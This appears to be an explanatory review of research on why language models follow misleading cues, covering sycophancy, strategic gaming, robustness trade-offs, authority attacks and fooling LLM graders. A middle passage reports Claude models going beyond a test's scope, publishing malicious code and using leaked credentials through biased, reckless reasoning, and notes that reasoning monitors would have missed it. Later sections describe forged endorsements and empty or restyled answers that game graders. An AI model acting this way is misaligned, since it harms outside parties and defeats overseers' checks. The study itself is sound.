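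Two changes to the prompt raised accuracy, though neither restored it to its original level. Telling the models to look for misleading cues before answering raised it by 5.6 points on text and 15.8 on images. Showing them an example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer raised it by 4.0 points on text and 24.9 on images.

Patients' guesses have a similar effect. In the simulated consultations of *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, 47% to 81% of the errors made by six older models matched the patient's mistaken self-diagnosis, compared with 33% expected by chance.

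#### Is it a wish to please or a response to information?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophantic models are mainly giving too much weight to information in the prompt. Researchers often attribute sycophancy instead to training models to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, exam questions with an added claim that favored a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually followed the source. It made little difference whether the prompt said the user would see the answer or only an independent grader would.

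The audience test is evidence against a model adjusting its answer to please the reader, but training for approval could still have created a general habit of giving in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model later trained as an assistant did.

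Whatever its origin, sycophancy is hard to reduce without making a model less responsive to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a source described as reliable. In half of the questions, the suggestion was right and the model's original answer was wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of the reliable source's suggestions, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 adopted more of the user's suggestions, but it also distinguished more between weak and strong support, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the two sources, compared with 6 for Opus 5. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source.

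#### Why a single sycophancy score misleads

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that how models rank in sycophancy depends on how the user disagrees. They replayed short conversations with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times, with and without one line of disagreement. In the main test, the models had judged whether someone's action was morally wrong, so the results measure changed verdicts, not errors. Some users stated the opposite opinion, while others challenged the answer without offering one. The models' rankings under these two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than with no pressure, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge (21.7 points) than to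 the opinion (13.1 points).

The effect of an opinion was also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied than on those it always answered the same way. This resembles the effect of the hints that multiplied a suggested answer's odds by a constant factor and so mostly changed close decisions. Sycophancy can therefore increase in a deployment just because the questions get harder, even if users are right as often as before. The pattern may not hold for every model or type of pressure, since Yao and colleagues found that most assistant models changed firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when an objection named an alternative answer.

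Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem either. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions based on web searches. With reasoning enabled, a user's false belief less often turned a correct answer into an uncertain one. But initially uncertain answers changed to the user's wrong answer more often, in 56.1% of cases for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao.

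### A false statement about the test environment

The people running a system can also create a false cue by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

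The statement that the models had no internet access was a cue that every machine they could reach belonged to the exercise, so attacking one would harm nobody outside it. Nobody meant the statement to mislead them, but the connection was open, so they could also reach machines outside the exercise, where an attack could do harm.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's database.

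In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It now thinks it gave too much weight to those statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

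The false statement does not fully explain the model's actions, because stronger evidence that the systems were real did not reliably stop them. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. With the stronger evidence, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns. An explicit message that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, though in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it. Anthropic therefore identifies recklessness as a second problem, separate from the biased reasoning.

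Claude Opus 4.7 relied on different cues. It recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, the model proceeded much less often. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

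A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when it came last in the prompt, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The false account of the environment could also mislead an overseer. Anthropic's tests found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

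### Averaging over edited inputs

An operator who knows which cue is unreliable can sometimes remove its influence without retraining the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the input. Suppose a user submits a solution to a mathematics problem and adds, "I think this solution is correct." The method creates three versions of the input, in which the user says the solution is correct, says it is incorrect, or says they are unsure. It then has the model grade each version and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. The user's actual opinion doesn't affect this average as long as it doesn't affect the weights.

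Matton and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on grading solutions and on telling attorneys from paralegals in short biographies. They trained the models on data where a cue, such as gender in the biographies, was strongly associated with one answer, then reversed the association in the test. The table gives the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

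| | Original input | Averaged over edits |
|---|---|---|
| Grading, trained with the cue | 0.062 | 0.725 |
| Occupation, trained with the cue | 0.271 | 0.930 |
| Grading, no extra training | 0.113 | 0.609 |
| Occupation, no extra training | 0.762 | 0.792 |

At 0.062, the models ranked the solutions almost exactly backwards because they followed opinions that were now usually wrong. Averaging removes that harm, but the models are still not good at grading, at 0.609. Without extra training, deleting the opinion worked about as well for ranking, at 0.619, although averaging gave more realistic probabilities. Both methods also discard the user's opinion when it is informative, so they suit cues of doubtful validity better than cues that are merely imperfect.

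#### Why the ideal weights are usually unknown

Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, equal weights rank examples correctly, but the probabilities can be wrong. Suppose the user either approves or disapproves of a solution, and in training users approved of 95% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. An approving comment then multiplies the model's odds that a solution is correct by 19, and a disapproving one divides them by 19. If a solution's content alone makes it 80% likely to be correct, the model's probability will be 98.7% with approval and 17.4% with disapproval. Weighting these two equally gives 58%, which is too low.

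The ideal weight for each version is how often its opinion accompanied such content in training. Here the weights are 77% for approval and 23% for disapproval, and the weighted average is 80%, which is correct.

Someone with access only to the trained model can see its predictions of 98.7% and 17.4%, but other training data could have produced the same two numbers. Suppose users had approved of half of the correct solutions and only about 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The solution would then be about 30% likely to be correct before considering approval, and the ideal weight for approval would be 15%. Unlabeled inputs from the deployment may not be enough to tell which training data the model had, because they show how often users approve now, not how approval was related to correctness in training. If users' opinions in the deployment are unrelated to correctness, those inputs fit both possibilities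 equally well.

Matton and colleagues can estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to the text of each edited version. This works if those probabilities reflect the same training data as the model's answers, and if the edits differ in probability only because of the cue. Their procedure tests for signs that these assumptions have failed, and uses equal weights if there are any or if the cue has little effect. For the models without extra training, it used equal weights on both tasks.

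## Why does a good cue fail once someone gains by faking it?

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. If families start reading on screens, this cue becomes less informative, whatever the school's admission rule. But if parents learn that the school counts books, they can fill an attic with unread ones, because books are cheap, as *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out. The cue then fails mostly for applicants whom the school would otherwise reject, and it fails more often the more weight the school gives it.

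The switch to screens is a distribution shift, which the school can correct for by re-estimating the cue's validity. But the parents are strategic senders, who shape an input to change the decision, so they will respond to a new rule too. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

### When does faking pay?

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury first publishes a rule *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. The Contestant has an input *x* and can change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The Contestant chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of:

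f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 in these units, so the Contestant gains by faking only if it gives up less than 2 to do so. The Jury takes this response into account when it chooses the rule, and tries to make decisions that are right for the original input.

Suppose a web page is reliable exactly when its author originally gave at least 10 references, and a model trusts any page with 10 or more. The model's trust is worth $10 to the page's owner, and each made-up reference costs $2. An owner will therefore fake up to four references for $8, but not five for $10. The model can respond by raising its threshold to 14.

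| Original references | Reliable? | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 6 to 9 | No | Accepted after faking | Rejected |
| 10 to 13 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted after adding references |
| 14 or more | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

The higher threshold makes every decision correct again, but the owners of some reliable pages now have to add useless references. In a similar example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the threshold rises from 50 to 52, and qualified people at 50 and 51 must raise their scores to reach it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost that a rule imposes on qualified people the "social burden".

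Raising the threshold works this well only if every owner has the same costs and gains and knows the rule. An owner who stands to gain $100 could afford 49 fake references and would pass either threshold. An honest author who doesn't know the rule would leave a reliable page at 12 references, and the model would reject it.

Hardt and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where each state has a price and moving between states costs the difference, as with books. The Jury can then do as well as possible by setting a threshold on price, and an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal threshold from examples. With arbitrary costs, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

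For a language model, the gain also depends on how many times it reads the fake. Suppose a forged page costs *C*, models read it *N* times, it raises the chance of the desired answer by *q*, and each such answer is worth *G* to the forger. The forgery pays if:

N × q × G > C

If a forged page costs $500, raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points per reading, and earns $1 per success, it pays for itself after 1,250 readings. It would lose money against a single reader. Cues that were reliable when each forgery could fool only a few people may therefore become unreliable when a widely used model follows them.

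Keeping the rule secret can make faking harder, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Anyone who can query a language model can try different versions of a page and see which one it repeats.

### Which cues survive?

A cue stays informative if unreliable senders would lose more than they gain by faking it, while reliable senders can provide it easily. If faking takes no effort and carries no risk, an unreliable sender can copy every visible feature of a reliable page, and the model can only accept both pages or reject both.

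The penalty for faking a cue can be a less effective message rather than lost money. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. Removing a link or phone number takes no effort, but it often defeats the purpose of the spam. Hardt and colleagues therefore assigned a high penalty to changing these features or the number of followers. They assigned a low penalty to changing the number of words or capital letters, since a spammer can write a longer message without losing anything.

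Their classifier, which took these costs into account, was more accurate than a standard linear support vector machine, even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong in several ways. But Hardt and colleagues chose the costs by judgement and calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing it. The experiment shows that rough knowledge of costs can help if spammers behave approximately as calculated.

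Some cues stay reliable even when people gain by faking them, because the easiest way to produce them is to get the answer right. A program that passes thorough tests its author hasn't seen probably works, since writing a working program is usually the easiest way to pass. A university crest is unreliable in this situation because someone can copy it without improving the research.

### Gaming and real improvement

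People can respond to a rule without deceiving anyone. A website owner who learns that models favor pages with references might look up the relevant trials and correct some errors along the way. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the thing being predicted, from improvement, which changes both.

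A software company might select applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule become more skilled. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising their skill. Either explanation would produce the same correlation between contributions and skill in the company's past data, so the company can't tell from the correlation which one is right.

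Miller and colleagues measure the effect of a rule *f* by the change in average true quality:

I(f) = average quality after people respond to f − average quality before

If the result is positive, the rule encourages improvement. They class all other rules as encouraging gaming.

Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only effects of quality, such as a test score, and not causes, such as how much someone has studied. In one of their examples, studying raises skill, skill raises the test score, and the rule uses only the score. Applicants can change how much they study, their score, or both, and making one change can affect how much effort the other takes. If studying makes the score easier to raise, then with one choice of numbers that fits the example, applicants study 0.5 units more, their skill rises by 0.5 and their scores rise by 1. If studying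 instead competes with practising test tricks, the same rule can make them study 0.5 units less, and their skill falls by 0.5 while their scores still rise.

Whether a cue stays reliable therefore depends on the easiest way to change it. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. An operator can't design such rules from past correlations alone, and plausible guesses can be wrong. For example, they cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity.

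### Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack

Combining many cues works well against random errors, which partly cancel out, but a sender can push all the cues in the same direction. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove how much accuracy a model can lose this way in a simple case.

The right answer is +1 or −1, each half the time. One robust cue, also +1 or −1, matches the right answer with probability *p*, for example 95%. There are also *d* weak cues, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the right answer. If *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak cue is right about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all the weak cues is right more than 99% of the time.

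Suppose every weak cue changes by 0.06. If the direction is random for each cue, their average typically moves by only about 0.0006, and accuracy barely changes. But an attacker who knows the right answer can move every cue toward the wrong answer. When the right answer is +1, the expected average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on this average is right less than 1% of the time. The robust cue still works because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

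The theorem applies to every possible classifier in this setting. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each cue by at least 2η, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With *p* = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% accuracy under attack. One with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% under attack. A classifier that uses only the robust cue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

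In an example with 1,000 inputs, the robust cue is right on 950 and wrong on 50. To reach 99% ordinary accuracy, the classifier can make at most 10 errors, so it can follow the robust cue on at most 10, or 20%, of the 50 inputs where that cue is wrong. The attack then makes the weak cues contradict the robust cue on the other 950 inputs, just as they do on those 50. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so it still follows the robust cue at most 20% of the time and gets at most 190 of the 950 right. On the original 50 inputs, the robust cue is already wrong and the attack makes the weak cues wrong too. The classifier could get some of these right only by making errors on ordinary inputs where all the cues agree, which would be a worse use of the 10 permitted errors.

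Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. In the best case for 99% ordinary accuracy, the 81% error rate under attack consists of 1% ordinary errors and 80% flipped answers. They also developed a training method that lets a designer trade one part against the other.

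#### How far does the theorem carry over to text?

More training data wouldn't remove the limit, because the theorem holds even for a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. But the theorem depends on the assumption that no other cue is both robust and more accurate. If such a cue exists, a model could be accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

The size of the trade-off also varies in practice. Tsipras and colleagues trained some image classifiers on ordinary images and others on images altered to mislead them. On handwritten digits with small alterations, training on altered images raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95% and left accuracy on unaltered images at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training against their strongest attack of the same type raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 42% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to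 80%.

Text has no direct equivalent of the limit on how much each pixel in these images can change, and a forger can rewrite an entire page. This makes style and layout even easier to fake than the weak cues in the theorem. But a model with a search tool can look for evidence the forger doesn't control, such as a trial's registration. The 19% therefore doesn't predict how often language models fail, and measured attacks are a better guide.

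The counting argument applies to other cases better than the specific number does. A model that follows style to be right when a more robust cue is wrong will also follow a forgery that reproduces that style perfectly.

Tsipras and colleagues add that classifiers trained on similar data tend to rely on the same weak cues, so an attack on one often works on another. This is probably only partly true of language models, since those Liao and Cao tested differed considerably in how strongly they responded to a masthead. Still, a forger may not need access to the model that will read the page.

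### How many fakes can a shortcut tolerate?

In the theorem's example, ordinary training produces a classifier that is over 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack, while training against attacks produces one that is 95% accurate on both. The first is more accurate overall only when attacks are rare. If its accuracies were exactly 99% and 1%, attacks would have to make up less than about 4% of inputs.

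The same calculation applies to a choice between a shortcut and careful reasoning. Suppose a shortcut is right on 95% of honest inputs and 10% of faked ones, while careful reasoning is right on 90% of both. If *s* is the share of fakes, the shortcut's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.85*s*. The shortcut is more accurate than careful reasoning as long as *s* is below 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%.

Errors on faked inputs can also do more harm, because the forger chooses cases where a wrong answer is profitable. Suppose an error on a fake does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one. The shortcut then gains *g* = 0.05 on each honest input and loses *c* = 0.8*k* on each fake. By the earlier threshold for hostile cases, *g*/(*g* + *c*), it is better only if *s* is below 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8*k*). For *k* = 1, this limit is again 5.9%. For *k* = 20, it falls to about 0.3%, or roughly 3 fakes in 1,000 inputs. Both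 limits are higher if careful reasoning also takes extra time or money.

#### The share of fakes depends on the rule

These limits are based on a fixed share of fakes, but senders fake more when faking is more profitable. Suppose a model receives 1,000 honest inputs a day, and 200 other senders are considering a fake. A successful fake is worth $50, and the senders' costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the model always uses the shortcut, a fake succeeds 90% of the time and is worth $45 on average, so the 45% of senders whose costs are below $45 will send one. If the model always reasons carefully, a fake is worth only $5 on average, and 5% of senders will send one. All errors count equally in this example.

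| The model uses the shortcut on | Fakes sent | Share of fakes | Errors on honest inputs | Errors on fakes | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 10 | 1.0% | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| A random quarter of inputs | 30 | 2.9% | 87.5 | 9 | 96.5 |
| All inputs | 90 | 8.3% | 50 | 81 | 131 |

An operator whose model reasons carefully would measure a share of 1.0%, well below the limit of 5.9%, and might conclude that the shortcut was safe. After the operator switched to the shortcut, the share would rise to 8.3%, and the model would make 30 more errors a day. The 1.0% was accurate, but it depended on the model reasoning carefully.

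An operator who anticipates how senders will respond, as the Jury does, can do better than by always or never using the shortcut. Using it on about a quarter of inputs, randomly chosen, gives nearly the fewest errors possible with these numbers. The model gains some of the shortcut's accuracy on honest inputs, while a fake still fails 70% of the time and isn't worth sending for most senders.

The result also depends on the senders' costs, which can fall even if the model stays the same. If a new writing tool halved those costs, the model that always used the shortcut would receive 180 fakes a day instead of 90.

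### Must simple rules fail against opponents?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that simple rules work in the physical world but fail against intelligent competitors. According to the description of his book *Thought in a hostile world* (2003), enemies make life hard partly by lying, hiding and seeming to be something they are not. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another", he writes in a passage that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig quote in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*. A ball doesn't change its flight to exploit the fielder's rule. Sterelny objects that most successful demonstrations of heuristics leave out competitors who adapt to exploit the rule being used.

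Defenders of the ecological approach disagree. Hertwig and Herzog (2009) propose that social intelligence isn't fundamentally different from other kinds of intelligence, and that simple heuristics can model important parts of both.

To test the claim about competitors, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran simulations in which ten policies played each other in games with randomly drawn payoffs. Both players chose an action at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, and each game was played only once. The games had 2 to 20 actions per player, and up to 80% of the payoffs were missing. The players' interests were aligned, opposed or unrelated, although never completely aligned or opposed. These are the most relevant of the ten policies:

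- **Level-1** chooses the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent acted at random. It ignores the opponent's payoffs.
- **Level-2** assumes that the opponent uses Level-1 and chooses the best reply.
- **MaxMin** chooses the action whose worst possible payoff is highest.
- **Nash equilibrium** looks for a pair of actions from which neither player would gain by changing only their own.

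In one example game, Level-1 can choose the action Up, which yields 58, 32 or 94 depending on the opponent's choice. Level-1 chooses Up because its average payoff, about 61, is higher than that of the other actions. A Level-2 opponent predicts this and chooses its own best reply, which leaves Level-1 with 32.

Level-1 averaged 27.4 points across all games and opponents, compared with 21.2 for the Nash equilibrium policy and 1.3 for random choice. Level-1 was also less sensitive to missing information. When interests were opposed and 20% of the payoffs were missing, the Nash policy matched its full-information choice less than 20% of the time.

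The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Nash equilibrium policy, because Spiliopoulos and Hertwig excluded equilibria in which players randomise and had the policy choose at random when no other equilibrium existed. This happened in 93% of the largest games with opposed interests. In games with a suitable equilibrium, the Nash policy was among the best on average, but simpler policies always did about as well.

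#### An opponent that predicts the rule

The games with opposed interests are closest to the problem of a forger.

| Policy | Average over opponents | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| MaxMin | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Level-2 | 12.4 | −39.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| Random choice | −4.3 | −15.3 |

Level-1 earned between 10 and 32 points against nine of the ten policies, including itself. It lost 23.5 points against Level-2, which gained 66.1. Level-1's high average therefore depends on few opponents predicting it. If the other policies remain equally common, Level-1 does better than MaxMin in these results until about one opponent in five uses Level-2. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's average gives Level-2 a weight of one in nine.

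The results are evidence that simple rules can succeed in competition. MaxMin, one of the simplest policies, made a profit against all ten opponents when interests were opposed. Level-2 is more complex than Level-1, but its worst result was even lower because Level-3 predicts it in turn. Sterelny's concern about opponents who respond to a rule is still justified, since Level-1 did worse than random choice in its worst case.

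Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, conclude that some simple heuristics perform very well even in highly competitive environments. Their summary combines games with opposed, unrelated and aligned interests, so Level-1 has a positive worst-case score of 7.9 even though it makes a loss in the games with opposed interests.

A forger who has studied a language model also has advantages that most opponents in these simulations lack. The forger can test a page on the model and revise it before publishing, whereas a Level-2 player assumes, correctly or not, that its opponent uses Level-1. The forger can also choose the topic and cues that make the model's rule most profitable to exploit, while chance determines the payoffs in the simulations. The simulated players meet only once and don't learn from earlier games, but a deployed model may use the same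 rule millions of times.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig acknowledge that learning could change their results. They expect Level-1 to remain useful in many environments, but expect Level-2 to become more common in games that reward outsmarting an opponent, because it is the best reply to Level-1. They did not simulate learning for the ten policies.

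## How often do attempts to exploit models' shortcuts succeed?

Measured success rates for faked cues range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the apparent source of the cue and the number of attempts.

These attempts exploit two different weaknesses. A forged sign of authority exploits a learned shortcut that leads the model to give the text too much weight as information. Hidden instructions exploit the lack of a firm boundary between data and instructions, so the model follows text it should only have processed as data. A model that never followed instructions in a web page could still treat false claims on that page as true.

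### Users who cite a false authority

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. The models answered each question alone, then again with a sentence claiming that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. The person varied, but the wrong option stayed the same. The table shows how often models switched to that option after first answering correctly.

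| | Subject expert | Majority of people | Student | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| All four | 41.1% | 12.5% | – | – |

The comparison between the expert and the majority is the most reliable, because the English sentences were otherwise nearly identical. The student had only "guessed", which may explain some of the lower rates in that column. Small differences are hard to interpret because Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence.

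The models answered with a single letter and without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to models that reason first. But *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that reasoning models were still susceptible to wrong endorsements, especially when the endorser was said to have more expertise. Models also became more confident in their errors when the endorser had high status.

Ravikiran and Vohra also attributed the wrong option to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma switched in 1.3% of cases at the lowest reliability and 58.6% at the highest, while Qwen switched in 26% to 28% of cases at every level. Qwen's behavior is the clearer example of a shortcut, because it responded to the presence of a source but not to its stated reliability.

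#### When is it worth following the expert?

A high switching rate doesn't show that following experts is a bad policy. With an irrelevant sentence added, the four models were right on 49.9% of the questions. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the expert had supposedly chosen the right option and fell to 30.0% when the expert was wrong. If *q* is the share of attributions that are right, following them raises accuracy when:

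84.9*q* + 30.0(1 − *q*) > 49.9

This holds if *q* is above about 36%. If real experts were right 90% of the time and invented ones were always wrong, the models would gain on average as long as fewer than about 60% of the attributions were invented. This threshold is high because the questions were hard for the models.

Accuracy can fall further on easier questions because models get more of them right to begin with. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note saying that a verified source supported a particular answer. GPT-5.4 was right 92.1% of the time without the note and 50.6% when the note supported a wrong answer. Even if GPT-5.4 always answered correctly when the note supported the right answer, the note would have to be right at least 84% of the time to improve its overall accuracy.

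#### A verified source and a user who claims expertise

Kumar and Chopra's note changed 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in each of seven of the eight models, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Grok 4.20 at the high end. The rate was 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the researchers could interpret only about 77% of its responses. Gemini's result shows that a capable model can resist this cue, at least on trivia.

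The note changed GPT-5.4's answers more often than Ravikiran and Vohra's expert did, perhaps partly because the models wrote free-form answers. The wording and the questions also differed.

Most models followed the same wrong answer much less often when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert than when it came from a verified source. GPT-5.4's error rate rose by 34.5 percentage points with the verified source and fell by 3.1 points with the user. Grok's rose by 79.6 points with the source and 0.8 points with the user. Some open-weight models distinguished less between the two, and in Qwen3.5 the user had 85% as much effect as the source.

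This gap gives a dishonest user an easy way around resistance to sycophancy, since anyone can attribute a claim to a source. Kumar and Chopra also found evidence that models process endorsements by sources and by users differently. When they removed the internal pattern associated with source endorsements in three open-weight models, agreement with wrong sources fell by 64 to 78 points. Removing the pattern for user endorsements lowered that agreement by at most 11 points. Training a model to stop deferring to users may therefore leave its deference to sources largely intact.

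#### How much depends on having a speaker?

An attribution also puts an answer in front of the model, and this might be enough to change its response. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read some added text and answered again. Except in the first two conditions, the text stated the same wrong answer six times. Initially correct answers became wrong at these rates:

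- **A request to check the answer:** 10.3%
- **Six neutral reminders:** 19.7%
- **Six statements with no speaker:** 66.5%
- **Six statements by numbered people:** 57.4%
- **Six statements by a panel of experts:** 79.4%
- **The statements in a retrieved reference:** 80.4%

The experts added 12.9 points to an effect that was already large without them. Comparing an expert panel only with a plain question would make the whole effect look like deference to authority. But repetition probably explains much of the effect that occurs without a speaker, and the models are small. Ravikiran and Vohra mentioned the wrong option only once, and Claude switched in 1.3% of cases when another AI had supposedly chosen it. A single mention therefore seems to have little effect on Claude unless the source is impressive.

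The models in Hu and Qu's study also followed repeated statements of the right answer. These statements corrected 63.1% of the models' initial errors when attributed to no one and 78.4% when attributed to the panel of experts. As with the multiple-choice questions, this tendency can help or harm, depending on who supplies the text.

### People whose work a model grades

Developers use language models as graders, both to rank other models and to reward them during training. Anyone who submits work to a grader can gain by appealing to its preferences. A model in training can gain in the same way, even without any intention to deceive.

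#### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one such case when a training run collapsed. The model had started to write only a few words that normally introduce a solution. The grader kept marking these responses correct, even though it could see the question and a reference answer and only had to check whether the response matched.

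The researchers then tested various graders with ten responses that contained no solution, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The table shows how often the graders accepted these responses across five sets of questions. The last column gives the rate for the most successful combination of response and question set.

| Grader | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
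| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An opening phrase is a good cue in ordinary grading because a solution almost always follows it. The cue fails here because training rewarded the phrase even when no solution followed.

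Most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B came from training on 160,000 ordinary grading examples, which lowered the average success rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues stress the benefit of adding 20,000 examples of empty openings, labelled as wrong, but these mattered more for the worst case than for the average. The grader's agreement with human graders remained high, so the added examples didn't make it reject good answers indiscriminately. The results don't show that it would resist a different trick.

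Asking graders to reason and then taking a majority vote lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger graders weren't reliably safer, as the two Qwen models in the table show.

#### Length and style

A submitter can also raise a grader's score by changing an answer's style but not its meaning. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, used an automated search to find such changes. The search succeeded in over 65% of cases within 25 attempts per answer, and typically added one to two points on a nine-point scale. The five graders, which included o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are mostly from 2025.

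Success meant only that a revised answer scored higher than the original, so trying more changes made success more likely. If each change had an independent 4% chance of raising the score, at least one of 25 changes would raise it 64% of the time. The size of the gains is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than the success rate.

Part of the gain may also come from better writing. In a test on automated reviews of research papers, the team compared its search with repeated general rewriting for fluency and clarity.

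| Grader | Original score | After general rewriting | After the style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.50 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.38 |

General rewriting produced more than half of the total gain for every grader except o3-mini. A human reviewer might also give a clearer paper a somewhat higher score. The additional gain from the style search, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.85 points, is more suspicious.

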